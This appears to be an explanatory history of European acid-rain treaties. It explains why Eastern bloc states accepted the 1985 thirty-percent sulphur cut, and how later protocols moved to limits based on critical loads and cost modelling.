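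## Why did Eastern states accept a thirty-percent sulphur cut in 1985?

A percentage cut can work even where national totals are unreliable. The first protocol to require sulphur cuts, signed in Helsinki in July 1985, used this kind of rule. Seven of its 21 signatories came from the Eastern bloc, counting Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Belarus. The seven included East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which had opposed any firm commitment on sulphur during the Convention talks.

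### West Germany changes sides

The change began in the West. In autumn 1981, Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) told West Germans that acid rain was killing their forests, and quoted experts who saw the forests as a "time bomb". The German word for forest dieback, *Waldsterben*, soon became familiar abroad. Dieter Jost, the West German delegate, writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that such magazine articles alarmed the public more than the many scientific papers behind them. His government changed its policy in 1982, just before a ministerial conference on acidification in Stockholm, and announced the change there. The ministers, most of them from Western countries, declared tall chimneys an obsolete solution.

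West Germany also had a way to make the cuts. Flue gas desulphurisation, which washes sulphur dioxide out of the smoke before it leaves the chimney, removes 80 to 95 per cent of the gas. German engineers had developed the technique, and West Germany now imported an improved version from Japan. But domestic cuts were not enough to protect the forests. Even in 2000, after reunification, Germany's own sources accounted for only 47 per cent of the sulphur that landed in the country, according to the source–receptor matrix in Sliggers and Kakebeeke. In the early 1980s East Germany was a very large foreign source, so West Germany had good reason to want Eastern countries in any agreement.

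### From Geneva to Munich

The Convention's Executive Body first met in Geneva from 7 to 10 June 1983, chaired by Valentin Sokolovsky of the Soviet Union. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every party cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993. Austria, Switzerland and West Germany presented their own strategy. The parties could not agree on a figure and recognised only a need to reduce sulphur emissions, or the amounts that crossed borders, "effectively" by 1993–95.

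Canada then gathered the willing countries in Ottawa in March 1984, partly hoping that the United States would join them. Ten governments promised the 30 per cent cut and became known as the "30 per cent club". Their declaration, printed in the Dutch treaty gazette (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag betreffende grensoverschrijdende luchtverontreiniging over lange afstand*, 1984), lists Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. (Kakebeeke's memoir mistakenly lists Britain in place of Finland.) The ten promised to cut their emissions, but invited other countries to cut either emissions or transboundary fluxes. Kakebeeke recalls that the Soviet Union complained about not being invited and claimed that it could already have promised 30 per cent, provided that the promise applied to fluxes.

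West Germany held a larger conference in Munich from 24 to 27 June, where the Soviet Union, East Germany and Bulgaria joined the pledge but Czechoslovakia did not. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three East-bloc nations agree with West to reduce pollution* described their decision as somewhat surprising. The conference set no target for all its participants, but it asked the Executive Body to make a specific agreement on sulphur its highest priority.

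The 30 per cent figure had little scientific basis. Jost remembers that a "very simple calculation" convinced the officials in Munich in one afternoon and evening. If a country fitted desulphurisation equipment to all its power stations that burned coal or high-sulphur oil, its national emissions would usually fall by about 30 per cent, and changes of fuel would reduce them further. The calculation was based on what governments could do and did not consider how much sulphur a lake or forest could tolerate.

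A working group chaired by the Canadian Jim Bruce took about half a year to turn the pledge into a treaty. Sokolovsky recalls that Britain tried to introduce an alternative text, and that the Soviet delegation opposed it and told countries that could not manage 30 per cent to let the others finish. Hans Martin, the Canadian scientist, remembers the talks as difficult until Sokolovsky and his Eastern colleagues agreed at the last minute. Both accounts can be right if the hesitation came mainly from the Soviet Union's allies. Kakebeeke writes that some of them did not want to follow Moscow, and that this became clear only during these negotiations.

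### Emissions "or their transboundary fluxes"

Article 2, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, obliged the parties to reduce their "national annual sulphur emissions or their transboundary fluxes by at ..." from 1980 levels, as soon as possible and by 1993 at the latest. A country that joined after 1990 could take until 1995. Each party also had to draw up a national programme and report every year on its emissions and how it had calculated them. The protocol had no penalties, and a party could withdraw after five years.

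The word "or" makes a great difference to a large country. Suppose that one releases 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year, 2 million of them near its western border and the rest far inland. Half the sulphur from the border region blows abroad, but only 2.5 per cent of the sulphur from the interior does. The country decides to clean up the border region alone:

| Region | Emissions in 1980 (million tonnes) | Flux in 1980 | Emissions in 1993 | Flux in 1993 |
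|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border region | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Interior | 8.00 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 0.20 |
| Whole country | 10.00 | 1.20 | 9.28 | 0.84 |

The flux falls by 30 per cent, from 1.20 to 0.84 million tonnes, so the country complies even though its national emissions have fallen by only 7.2 per cent. If emissions in the interior had grown by a tenth, to 8.8 million tonnes, the country could still have complied by cutting emissions in the border region to 1.24 million, and its total would have been slightly higher than in 1980. A small country gains much less from the option because most of its chimneys are close to a border.

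This was less of a loophole than it looks for the countries downwind, since they cared about the sulphur that reached them. People living near the inland chimneys, however, would have gained nothing. A more practical objection is that Moscow calculated the Soviet fluxes itself, and other countries could not fully check the results.

Geography explains the flux option better than Soviet secrecy about the emissions map, which is the reason Kakebeeke gives. A cut in a national total does not require a map, and the protocol made every party report its national total anyway. The Soviet plans that Sokolovsky describes covered only the European part of the country, while a promise to cut "national" emissions would have included Siberia and the huge smelters at Norilsk. The flux option let Moscow comply without cutting emissions there. None of the negotiators gives this reason in his memoir, but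 it fits both the plans and the protocol's text.

### Gas in place of coal

According to Sokolovsky, the Soviet Union supported the cut because it would cost almost nothing extra. Soviet engineers had considered desulphurisation, but the authorities rejected a project to equip the large units of the Ryazan power station, south-east of Moscow, because it was very expensive. Meanwhile, the country was replacing coal and fuel oil with natural gas, which contains hardly any sulphur, for economic reasons. Sokolovsky writes that existing plans would reduce sulphur dioxide emissions in the European part of the Soviet Union by at least 43 per cent between 1980 and 1993. Officials compared the possible targets and deadlines with these plans and found the Nordic proposal acceptable.

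The evidence for the 43 per cent figure is Sokolovsky's own account, given two decades later. He adds that the plans were "fully implemented", citing a 50.3 per cent fall in emissions in European Russia between 1980 and 1993. But that figure covers Russia alone, and by 1993 the Soviet Union had broken up and its industry was in steep decline, so it cannot show how much gas alone would have reduced emissions. Björkbom prefers a political explanation for Soviet behaviour, but he lends Sokolovsky some indirect support by agreeing that many countries met the protocol through gas and nuclear power stations they had planned long before.

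The gas plans also help explain the bargaining. A government that expects a fall of 43 per cent can easily promise 30, and it has no reason to help Britain weaken the text. This gave Moscow less reason to refuse, but it could have carried out the same plans without signing anything, so it must have expected some benefit from the promise itself.

### The missile dispute

Björkbom thinks the Soviet Union gained a chance to divide NATO. In 1983 the alliance was preparing to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet SS-20s. Many West Europeans opposed this, particularly on the left and among the Greens, and many of them also wanted action on acid rain. Björkbom suggests that the Soviet Union could appeal to them by supporting the Nordic proposal, which the United States and Britain rejected.

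Björkbom's main evidence is a scene at the June 1983 meeting. After the American and British delegations had attacked the Nordic proposal, Sokolovsky adjourned the session and consulted his allies within earshot of most of the other delegates. The Eastern countries had at first opposed the proposal, but now all but one reserved their position in a friendly way. Björkbom doubts that they had changed their minds about the environment so quickly. This is good evidence that the bloc coordinated its position for tactical reasons, but the link to the missiles is his own inference, which he presents only as the most likely explanation. Sokolovsky does not mention missiles. He says that the Soviet Union supported the proposal "implicitly", which could well describe the same friendly reservation.

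Newspapers from 1984 show that Moscow did connect the arms race with the environment. The Soviet Union stayed away from the May preparatory talks for the Munich conference. At the conference, it joined Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Belarus in proposing a preamble about the disastrous effects of the arms race on the environment, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Conference to debate tackling air pollution*. The American delegation replied that an environmental conference was no place to discuss nuclear weapons. The dispute delayed the final document until both sides accepted a sentence linking environmental protection to "peace and security", as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported.

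The Soviet Union used the Munich conference to campaign against the missiles, but the order of events counts against the idea that it made the sulphur pledge for that purpose. The first missiles were already arriving in West Germany, Britain and Italy by the time of the conference, although Björkbom places the deployment after the signing of the protocol. A gesture to West German voters might still have helped to stop the missiles in June 1983, but a year later the pledge mainly gave a success to the West German government that had let them in. According to the Christian Science Monitor, that government had called the conference chiefly to draw the Soviet bloc into joint projects despite the tension over the missiles, and it was delighted with the result. NATO was also divided over sulphur without Soviet help, since six of the ten governments that made the pledge in Ottawa belonged to the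 alliance.

Björkbom also wonders whether Mikhail Gorbachev's rise made a difference. Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, nine months after Munich, so he may have made the signing easier but cannot explain the earlier pledge.

A simpler motive was that Soviet forests were also being damaged. In Munich the chief Soviet delegate, Yuri Izrael, said that deciduous trees were replacing large areas of pine because the conifers could not regenerate. In Belarus, the share of oaks had fallen from 4.8 to 3.9 per cent, probably because of pollution. Soviet officials were almost never so frank at international meetings. The Soviet Union had concluded in the 1970s that it received more acid from abroad than it sent west, and a rule requiring its neighbours to cut their sulphur emissions would have reduced the amount it received.

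If Sokolovsky reports the gas plans correctly, they best explain why the Soviet Union could accept a 30 per cent cut. The promise was worth making because it brought several benefits, including less acid pollution from neighbouring countries and a chance to side with West Germany and the Nordic countries against Washington. The missile dispute probably affected the timing and presentation more than the decision.

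### Who signed and who ratified

Twenty-one governments signed the protocol, according to the signature pages in the United Nations Treaty Series. A British minister read the same 21 names into the parliamentary record in November 1985 (Hansard 1985). The memoirs disagree on the number, with Björkbom and Kakebeeke giving 21 and Jost and Martin 19. The lower number comes from later record-keeping. The United Nations' current official record, *Protocole à la Convention sur la pollution atmosphérique transfrontière à longue distance*, counts 19 signatories because East Germany and Czechoslovakia no longer exist, and mentions their signatures only in notes. Kakebeeke also names Czechoslovakia among the big sulphur exporters that stayed outside the protocol, but Czechoslovakia signed on 9 July 1985 and gave formal approval on 26 November 1986.

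| | Signed and ratified | Signed but did not ratify | Signed the Convention but not the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern bloc | Soviet Union, Soviet Ukraine, Soviet Belarus, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | East Germany | Poland, Romania |
| Other countries | Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | none | Britain, Greece, Holy See, Iceland, Ireland, Portugal, San Marino, Spain, Turkey, United States, Yugoslavia |

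Canada ratified first, in December 1985. The Soviet Union and Soviet Belarus followed on 10 September 1986, Hungary a day later, and Bulgaria and Soviet Ukraine within the next three weeks, which suggests that they had agreed on the timing. All five ratified before Norway, one of the treaty's strongest supporters, which did so in November. Austria provided the sixteenth and last ratification needed, and the protocol entered into force on 2 September 1987. Six of those sixteen states were from the Eastern bloc. Italy was the last signatory to ratify, in 1990.

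Gas does not explain why the Soviet Union's allies signed. An opinion article in The New York Times claimed that Moscow had sharply reduced its oil deliveries after 1980 and that East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia had turned to brown coal as a result. If so, Soviet energy policy made the 30 per cent sulphur cut easier for the Soviet Union and harder for these three allies, which had the dirtiest coal.

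East Germany promised the cut and signed the protocol but did not ratify it. When it made the pledge, it had gone through two five-year plans without a funded environmental programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *East Germany disputes its status as the most polluted country in Europe*. Its sulphur dioxide emissions barely changed in the four years after it signed. Signing without ratifying gave East Germany credit abroad without binding it to make the cut. Czechoslovakia, which had refused the pledge in Munich, eventually went further than East Germany. Its officials had begun to admit that their forests were probably dying faster than any others in Europe. This may have changed their minds, and so may pressure from Moscow.

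### Poland stays out

Poland could not sign the protocol because only parties to the Convention could do so, and only between 8 and 12 July 1985. The ratification table in Certifico's *Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution 1979* (2022) shows that Poland ratified the Convention on 19 July, one week too late. States could still join the protocol at any time from 13 July, but Poland and Romania never did.

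Coal is the more likely reason Poland did not sign. Polish emissions had risen by about 5 per cent since 1980, so reaching 70 per cent of the 1980 level would have meant cutting them by a third in eight years, with an economy in crisis and no money for foreign equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), a Polish Communist Party report admitted in December 1985 that big plants switched off the air-cleaning equipment they already had to save power. But East Germany faced much the same difficulty and signed anyway, so coal does not fully explain Poland's decision. Poland may have been less willing to promise a cut it did not expect to make.

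### Britain's objections

The British government publicly explained its refusal to sign. In May 1984 it told Parliament that acid deposition needed more research before anyone could choose cost-effective measures, and that the state electricity and coal boards were funding a five-year, £5 million study (Hansard, 1984). Norway's prime minister wrote to Margaret Thatcher that October urging Britain to join, but it did not (Willoch, 1984). Just before the Helsinki meeting, the minister William Waldegrave added that the protocol took no account of cuts made before 1980, and that it would be wrong to commit Britain to the investment needed to guarantee a 30 per cent cut by 1993. Britain aimed to reach the same figure by the end of the 1990s (Hansard, 1985).

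Britain was right that the figure had a weak scientific basis, as both Jost and Björkbom acknowledge. The choice of 1980 as the base year also penalised countries that had cut emissions earlier. The Netherlands had made this complaint before it joined the club, and the United States made it in Munich. By Waldegrave's figures, British emissions fell by about 24 per cent between 1970 and 1980, but this reduction did not count towards the target.

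The cuts since 1980 did count towards the target, however, which weakens the argument about cost. In Munich, Waldegrave had objected to a binding 30 per cent "on top of" a fall of nearly 20 per cent since 1980 (Hansard (1984)). But the 30 per cent was measured from 1980 levels, so that fall would have covered almost two-thirds of it. The government's other figures imply a smaller fall, of about 13 per cent. Depending on which figure is right, Britain would have had to cut its emissions by a further eighth or a further fifth in nine years. Poland, a much poorer country, faced a larger cut.

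The British government mainly objected to guaranteeing a cut. Emissions had been falling without much spending on sulphur control and might continue to fall, but a treaty would have obliged Britain to install expensive equipment if they did not. Björkbom adds that British resistance "evaporated" once the government had won its fight with the coal miners' union and could deregulate the state-owned energy industry. Britain never joined the 1985 protocol, though it later supported deeper cuts under a different one.

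## How did later protocols replace equal cuts with limits based on damage?

The 1985 protocol set the same percentage cut for every party, regardless of where its sulphur was deposited. EMEP figures for 1995, reprinted in Sliggers and Kakebeeke, show that the effect of a cut depends on which country makes it. If the Netherlands cuts its sulphur dioxide emissions by 1,000 tonnes, deposition falls by 151 tonnes in the Netherlands, 116 in Germany and 24 in Poland. The same cut in Poland reduces deposition by 330 tonnes in Poland, 25 in Germany and less than one in the Netherlands.

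A flat percentage cut is also the same whether the sulphur lands on limestone or granite, and however much the cut costs. Northern Europe had the most sensitive ecosystems, while the south and east had more cheap ways left to reduce emissions. A second, deeper round of equal cuts would have made some governments spend heavily to remove sulphur that did little harm.

### How much acid can a lake take?

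The alternative to equal cuts was to base limits on the damage pollution causes. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest annual deposition that is unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term. Scandinavian scientists and officials, above all Jan Nilsson of the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, developed the idea during the 1980s. Very few people believed in it when it was first presented to the Convention's Working Group on Effects in 1987, but a workshop at Skokloster in Sweden in early 1988 won over many of the doubters.

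For a lake, the calculation compares the acid that arrives with what the surrounding land can neutralise. Rock and soil release calcium, magnesium and similar substances, known as base cations. Chemists count acids and base cations in equivalents, a measure of electrical charge, so that one equivalent of base cations offsets one of acid. A common formula is:

critical load = *R* × (*B* − *A*)

*R* is the water that runs off the land each year, *B* is the concentration of base cations in the water before acid rain began, and *A* is the reserve of neutralising capacity that the fish need. Suppose a metre of water runs off each year, the water naturally held 50 milliequivalents of base cations per cubic metre, and trout need a reserve of 20. The critical load is then 1 × (50 − 20) = 30 milliequivalents per square metre a year. An equivalent of sulphur weighs 16 grams, so the lake can take 4.8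 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year. In limestone country, *B* might be 1,000, and the critical load would be over thirty times as high.

Two of these numbers are hard to determine. Nobody can measure *B* today in a lake that has received acid rain for decades, because the acid washes extra calcium out of the soil, so modellers must estimate the original value. *A* depends on what people want to protect, and the choice between crustaceans and salmon, for example, is partly political. Sliggers and Kakebeeke reprint a Swedish chart on which crustaceans decline first as the water turns acidic, salmon die out at a pH of about 5.5, and little but white moss thrives below about 4.5.

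The calculation for a forest soil is similar. If weathering and dust supply 450 equivalents of base cations per hectare a year and the timber harvest removes 200, then 250 remain to neutralise acid. A common limit for protecting roots also allows the acid to dissolve some aluminium, as long as the soil water contains no more aluminium atoms than calcium and magnesium atoms combined. Aluminium carries three charges per atom, while calcium and magnesium carry two, so this allows another 375 equivalents. The total of 625 equivalents corresponds to 10 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year, ignoring nitrogen and the small amount of free acid in the soil water.

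Both calculations describe a final balance, so the critical load shows whether damage will eventually come but not when. A forest can receive too much acid for decades before its soil runs out of base cations, and the soil then recovers slowly.

In 1990 the Netherlands set up a centre in Bilthoven to turn such calculations into maps of Europe. By 1991, 14 parties had named a national institute to supply data. The centre used its own database of soils, forests and weather for the others, so the maps covered them too. One early map showed the deposition that would protect 99 per cent of forest soils, while later ones aimed at 95 per cent of ecosystems. A government downwind of large emitters had some reason to exaggerate its land's sensitivity, since a lower critical load meant larger cuts abroad. A shared manual of methods made such exaggeration harder.

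### One lake, two countries

Suppose, using invented figures, that the lake in the first example receives 8 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year, all of it from two countries that each release a million tonnes. Country A is close to the lake and can still cut its emissions cheaply, while Country B is further away and cannot.

| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur reaching the lake now (kg per hectare) | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
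| Cost per tonne cut | £300 for the first 400,000 tonnes, then £500 | £600 | |
| **Both cut 40%:** cost | £120 million | £240 million | £360 million |
| Sulphur reaching the lake | 3.84 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| **A cuts 50%, B nothing:** cost | £170 million | £0 | £170 million |
| Sulphur reaching the lake | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Both plans bring the lake down to its critical load, but the unequal one costs less than half as much. Even at £500 a tonne, country A is a much better place to cut, because each tonne it emits adds four times as much to the lake as a tonne from country B.

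Country A will not like this plan because it pays £50 million more than under equal cuts, while B saves £240 million. If B gave A £60 million, both would be better off than under equal cuts, but nothing in the calculation obliges B to pay. The calculated plan would change if there were a second sensitive lake close to B.

### RAINS

Europe had dozens of polluting countries and hundreds of map squares to protect, so the calculation needed a computer. In 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), where Eastern and Western scientists worked together near Vienna, began building the RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) model.

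RAINS calculates each country's emissions from the fuel it burns. It then ranks the country's available control measures from cheapest to most expensive, which gives a curve showing the cost of cutting each additional tonne. The model uses EMEP's source–receptor matrix to convert emissions into deposition in each grid square, and compares that deposition with the square's critical load.

A government can use the chain to see what a proposed set of cuts would achieve. The negotiators mostly needed the reverse, the cheapest set of cuts that would meet a given target. In mathematical terms, the model looks for emissions *E* that

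minimise the sum over all countries *i* of *cᵢ*(*Eᵢ*)

while, in every square *j*, *bⱼ* + the sum over all countries of *tᵢⱼEᵢ* ≤ *Lⱼ*

Here *cᵢ* is the cost to country *i* of reducing its emissions to *Eᵢ*, *tᵢⱼ* is the deposition in square *j* from each tonne that country *i* emits, *bⱼ* is background deposition that no country in the model can control, and *Lⱼ* is the limit for that square.

This method is sensitive to a few extreme squares. A single square with a very low critical load can force large cuts on half of Europe, even when the figure for that square is doubtful. The modellers later changed RAINS to prevent this. They also overestimated costs, because the model counted equipment such as desulphurisation plants but left out savings from burning gas instead of coal or using less energy. Desulphurisation itself eventually cost half what people had expected in the early 1980s.

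In the talks on a second sulphur protocol, negotiators compared RAINS with two other models, from London and York. The results differed mainly because the modellers used different input data. Outsiders could examine the data, but only a few experts understood RAINS in detail, so most governments had to rely on advisers they trusted. The successor to RAINS, GAINS, also covers greenhouse gases.

### The Soviet case for critical loads

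Several countries stayed out of the 1985 protocol, and Valentin Sokolovsky writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that this led Soviet experts to conclude that identical obligations for everyone were "not productive". In the talks on nitrogen oxides, the Soviet delegation therefore insisted on critical loads. Sokolovsky dates this to 1984, which must be too early if it was a reaction to a protocol signed in 1985. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed a working group on strategies for cutting emissions, and Sokolovsky became its chairman.

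Scandinavians had a better claim to the idea, but the Soviet interest in it makes sense. Under a limit based on damage, a smelter need cut little if its fumes fall on land that can absorb them, or far from any border. This suited the Soviet Union, a very large country that had already insisted on counting transboundary fluxes. The British government had objected that the 30 per cent cut had no scientific basis, and could hardly say the same of critical loads. It also came to prefer them, and told Parliament in January 1991 that the next sulphur agreement should use them (Hansard (1991)).

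The Soviet position contained a tension, because modellers could not make full use of critical loads without the emissions map that Moscow still refused to release.

### Nitrogen oxides and solvents

The protocol on nitrogen oxides, signed in Sofia on 1 November 1988, mentioned critical loads but did not use them to set limits. Emissions had been rising with road traffic. According to Hansard (1988), the parties had to return emissions to 1987 levels by 1994, apply suitable standards to vehicles and industrial plants, and adopt policies based on critical loads by 1996. As under the 1985 protocol, a country could count transboundary fluxes instead of emissions. The treaty text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1992), also required the parties to start negotiating further cuts within six months of the protocol taking effect, taking account of "internationally accepted critical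 loads".

Some delegations in Sofia thought critical loads "unrealistic" for Western Europe and preferred to rely on the best available technology. They got the words "critical loads" removed from the name of the new working group, which became the Working Group on Abatement Strategies.

Britain and 24 other countries signed the protocol. The Soviet Union signed on the first day, according to IEADB, a database of environmental treaties at the University of Oregon. Soviet Ukraine, Soviet Belarus, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined too. Poland signed but took more than twenty years to ratify. The freeze was a modest demand, and it was the last emissions limit under the Convention that Moscow ratified.

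The 1991 protocol dealt with volatile organic compounds, vapours from petrol, solvents and paints that react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone. It let each country choose between three rules. Most promised to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 1999, usually from 1988 levels. Countries with low emissions, such as Bulgaria and Hungary, could freeze them. The third rule, based on a Canadian proposal, required a 30 per cent cut in regions whose pollution crossed a border and a freeze for the country as a whole. Hans Martin, the Canadian scientist, explains that Canada wanted to limit controls to those regions because a nationwide cut made little sense in a very large country. This rule would have suited Russia as well, but neither the Soviet Union nor Russia signed.

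### The Oslo Protocol of 1994

The second sulphur protocol was the first to derive its cuts from critical loads and costs. In early model runs, deposition stayed above the critical load in parts of Europe even if every country used all the available technology. The negotiators therefore had to agree on how much damage to accept for the time being.

They first asked each government to name a target for its own territory that took account of cost as well as ecology. But some governments named no target, and those that did could choose one that mainly burdened their neighbours. The working group dropped the idea in 1992 and considered other rules, such as allowing deposition to exceed the critical load by 50 or 100 per cent everywhere, or protecting the same share of ecosystems in each square.

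Norway had meanwhile suggested reducing the excess by the same percentage everywhere, and the negotiators settled on 60 per cent. The lake in the example receives 8 kilograms per hectare and can take 4.8, so the excess is 3.2. Cutting that by 60 per cent removes 1.92 kilograms and leaves the lake receiving 6.08. It would still turn acidic, but more slowly. The new approach therefore kept an equal percentage but applied it to the excess pollution in each place instead of to each country's emissions.

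Countries then bargained over national figures, starting from one of the RAINS scenarios. Britain promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 80 per cent from 1980 levels by 2010, Poland by 66 per cent, and Russia by 40 per cent in the part of the country that EMEP covered. The protocol's text, available from the Czech Chamber of Deputies, calls such figures "calculated and internationally optimized allocations". The protocol dropped the option of counting fluxes because the end of the Cold War had removed the reason for it.

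According to the modellers' chapter in Sliggers and Kakebeeke, the unequal cuts saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts that would have protected ecosystems to the same extent. The exact sum is doubtful, because the people who estimated it had helped to build the models and their cost estimates were too high. But costs and ecosystem sensitivity varied so much across Europe that there is little doubt the unequal cuts saved money. Grennfelt reports that scientists and officials at a 2017 symposium also concluded that optimised calculations had served the negotiations better than voluntary pledges.

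The negotiators also discussed how to share the cost of the cuts. The Netherlands proposed that richer countries pay part of the cost of cuts elsewhere. Most potential donors opposed this, and Central and East European governments showed little interest, probably because their economies had shrunk so much that they could comply without expensive equipment. Norway argued for joint implementation, under which a country with high costs can cut less if another with low costs cuts more. This is harder for sulphur than for carbon dioxide, because changing where emissions are cut also changes where acid falls, and a third country may receive more of it. The parties agreed on rules in 1998, but by 2004 nobody had proposed a case.

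### Metals, pesticides and Gothenburg

The two protocols signed in Aarhus in 1998 did not use critical loads. The heavy metals protocol required parties to bring emissions of lead, cadmium and mercury below their 1990 levels, set limits for large plants and phased out leaded petrol. The other covered persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down very slowly and build up in animals and people. It banned or restricted pesticides such as DDT and industrial chemicals such as PCBs, and required cuts in by-products of burning such as dioxins. Metals and persistent chemicals accumulate for decades, and scientists were still working out critical loads for metals in 2004.

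The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 returned to the method used in Oslo and applied it to several pollutants at once. The preamble, as InforMEA gives it, calls this a "multi-effect, multi-pollutant approach". Nitrogen oxides acidify soil, over-fertilise it and help to form ozone, so a separate treaty for each pollutant would have missed some of the cheapest combinations of cuts. Each country received its own ceilings, to be met by 2010, for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia, which comes mostly from manure and fertiliser. Officials needed more than thirty model runs to understand the costs and benefits well enough to agree how ambitious to be, and the final ceilings were still weaker than those in the scenario they had used for the talks.

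In 2012 the parties amended the protocol to add fine particles and replace the ceilings with percentage cuts from 2005 levels by 2020. The percentages differ by country, unlike the equal cuts of 1985, but they share one advantage with that earlier rule. A newly discovered source of emissions interferes less with meeting a percentage cut than with meeting a fixed ceiling, provided the country also corrects its 2005 figure.

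| Protocol | How it sets the obligation | Soviet Union or Russia | Bulgaria, Hungary, Czech Republic and Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | Same freeze for all | Joined | Joined |
| Volatile organic compounds, 1991 | Choice of three rules | Did not sign | Joined |
| Sulphur, 1994 | Critical loads and costs | Signed but did not ratify | Joined |
| Heavy metals, 1998 | 1990 levels and technical standards | Did not sign | Joined |
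| Persistent organic pollutants, 1998 | Bans, restrictions and 1990 levels | Did not sign | Joined |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | Critical loads, ozone and costs | Did not sign | Joined |

The Soviet Union had argued for critical loads, but Russia never became a party to either protocol that used them. Ukraine also signed the Oslo Protocol without ratifying it, and did not sign the Gothenburg Protocol. The four Central European states had another reason to join the protocols, because they wanted to enter the European Union, whose air pollution rules were generally stricter.

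### Who checks compliance?

The Oslo Protocol provided for an Implementation Committee, and in 1997 the Executive Body set one up to cover all the protocols. A party can refer itself or another party to the committee, and the Convention's secretariat can refer a country whose reports suggest a breach. The committee examines the case and advises the Executive Body, which can ask the country for an explanation and a timetable but cannot fine it.

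Norway, long the keenest supporter of strict limits, was one of the first countries to face a compliance case. It missed its target for volatile organic compounds, largely because vapour escaped when tankers loaded oil in the North Sea. The case dates from 2001, and a UNECE list of decisions shows that the Executive Body was still dealing with it in 2008. Other cases concerned countries that had sent their emission reports late or not at all.

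Harald Dovland and two other officials write in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that the lack of strong penalties was not a serious drawback. They had worked within the system for years, so they may have judged it kindly. Seven years is a long time to spend discussing a missed target, but a committee with harsher powers might have discouraged countries from ratifying or from reporting their own failures. The committee also depends on figures supplied by governments, which EMEP's experts review every year.

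### The revision of the Gothenburg Protocol

In December 2023 the parties agreed to revise the Gothenburg Protocol again, according to UNECE's *Governments in Europe and North America agree to revise Gothenburg Protocol*. At its session of 8–11 December 2025, the Executive Body agreed on how to calculate the new cuts. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that the aim is to halve the damage to health and ecosystems across the UNECE region between 2015 and 2040.

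The size of the cuts depends heavily on how the modellers count the damage. They will assume that the population stays the same, although Europe is ageing and older people are more vulnerable to dirty air. This assumption makes the target easier to reach on paper, and AirClim expects the target to require little of the European Union beyond its existing laws. The parties have also not decided whether to halve the damage to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. The first option would require much larger cuts, especially in ammonia.

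Delegations also disagree about the protocol's technical rules for ammonia from farming, which Britain wants to turn into voluntary guidance and others want to keep as a formal annex. There was more agreement on black carbon, or soot, as most governments want to require countries to report their emissions of it. Pollution Online's *To Further Tackle Air Pollution, Progress Continues On Gothenburg Protocol Revision* (2025), which reprints UNECE's statement, adds that the parties want new rules for factories and vehicles to focus on the needs of countries that have not yet joined.

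Most of those countries are in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Representatives of Moldova, Armenia, Kazakhstan and other countries attended a meeting on the technical rules in October 2025, and German public money and industry funds paid for their travel (TFTEI (2025)). The EU considers the large number of technical requirements one of the main barriers to ratification. In May 2026 it proposed shorter annexes that cover only the most important sources (Council of the European Union, *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026)). It also suggested that countries without adequate inventories could start with interim targets calculated by GAINS and confirm them once their own figures had improved. This would let countries join before they could measure their emissions properly, but their first targets would depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

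At the same meeting, the EU supported extending the negotiations to 2028. Ruyssenaars (2026), in *Updates from the Convention*, gives a possible timetable in which the scientists finish their work in December 2027 and the parties conclude the revision by December 2028. As of 5 December 2026, the Executive Body was due to decide on it at its session on 7–10 December, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*.

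## Did the treaty or economic collapse cut Eastern emissions after 1989?

The 1985 protocol required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent by 1993. By 1995, the Eastern countries that had joined were emitting half as much sulphur as in 1980. But in the meantime communist rule had ended, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had broken up, and the region had gone through a deep recession. Syke, the Finnish environment institute, credits cooperation between scientists and policymakers for the fall in Europe's emissions. Judging by the figures, economic decline seems to have been the main cause in the East.

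### Members and non-members

The table shows national sulphur dioxide emissions in thousands of tonnes, from Vestreng and colleagues. Poland and Romania signed the Convention but never joined the 1985 protocol.

| | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (EMEP area) | 7,323 | 6,350 | 6,113 | 3,101 | 2,263 | 1,858 |
| Ukraine | 3,849 | 3,463 | 3,921 | 2,342 | 1,599 | 1,145 |
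| Belarus | 740 | 690 | 888 | 344 | 162 | 97 |
| Bulgaria | 2,050 | 2,314 | 2,007 | 1,477 | 918 | 929 |
| Czech Republic and Slovakia | 3,037 | 2,890 | 2,418 | 1,329 | 391 | 324 |
| Hungary | 1,633 | 1,404 | 1,011 | 705 | 486 | 240 |
| **All these members** | 18,632 | 17,111 | 16,358 | 9,298 | 5,819 | 4,593 |
| Poland | 4,100 | 4,300 | 3,278 | 2,381 | 1,507 | 1,286 |
| Romania | 1,055 | 1,255 | 1,310 | 882 | 727 | 685 |
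| **Both non-members** | 5,155 | 5,555 | 4,588 | 3,263 | 2,234 | 1,971 |
| Germany (East and West) | 7,514 | 7,732 | 5,289 | 1,708 | 630 | 559 |

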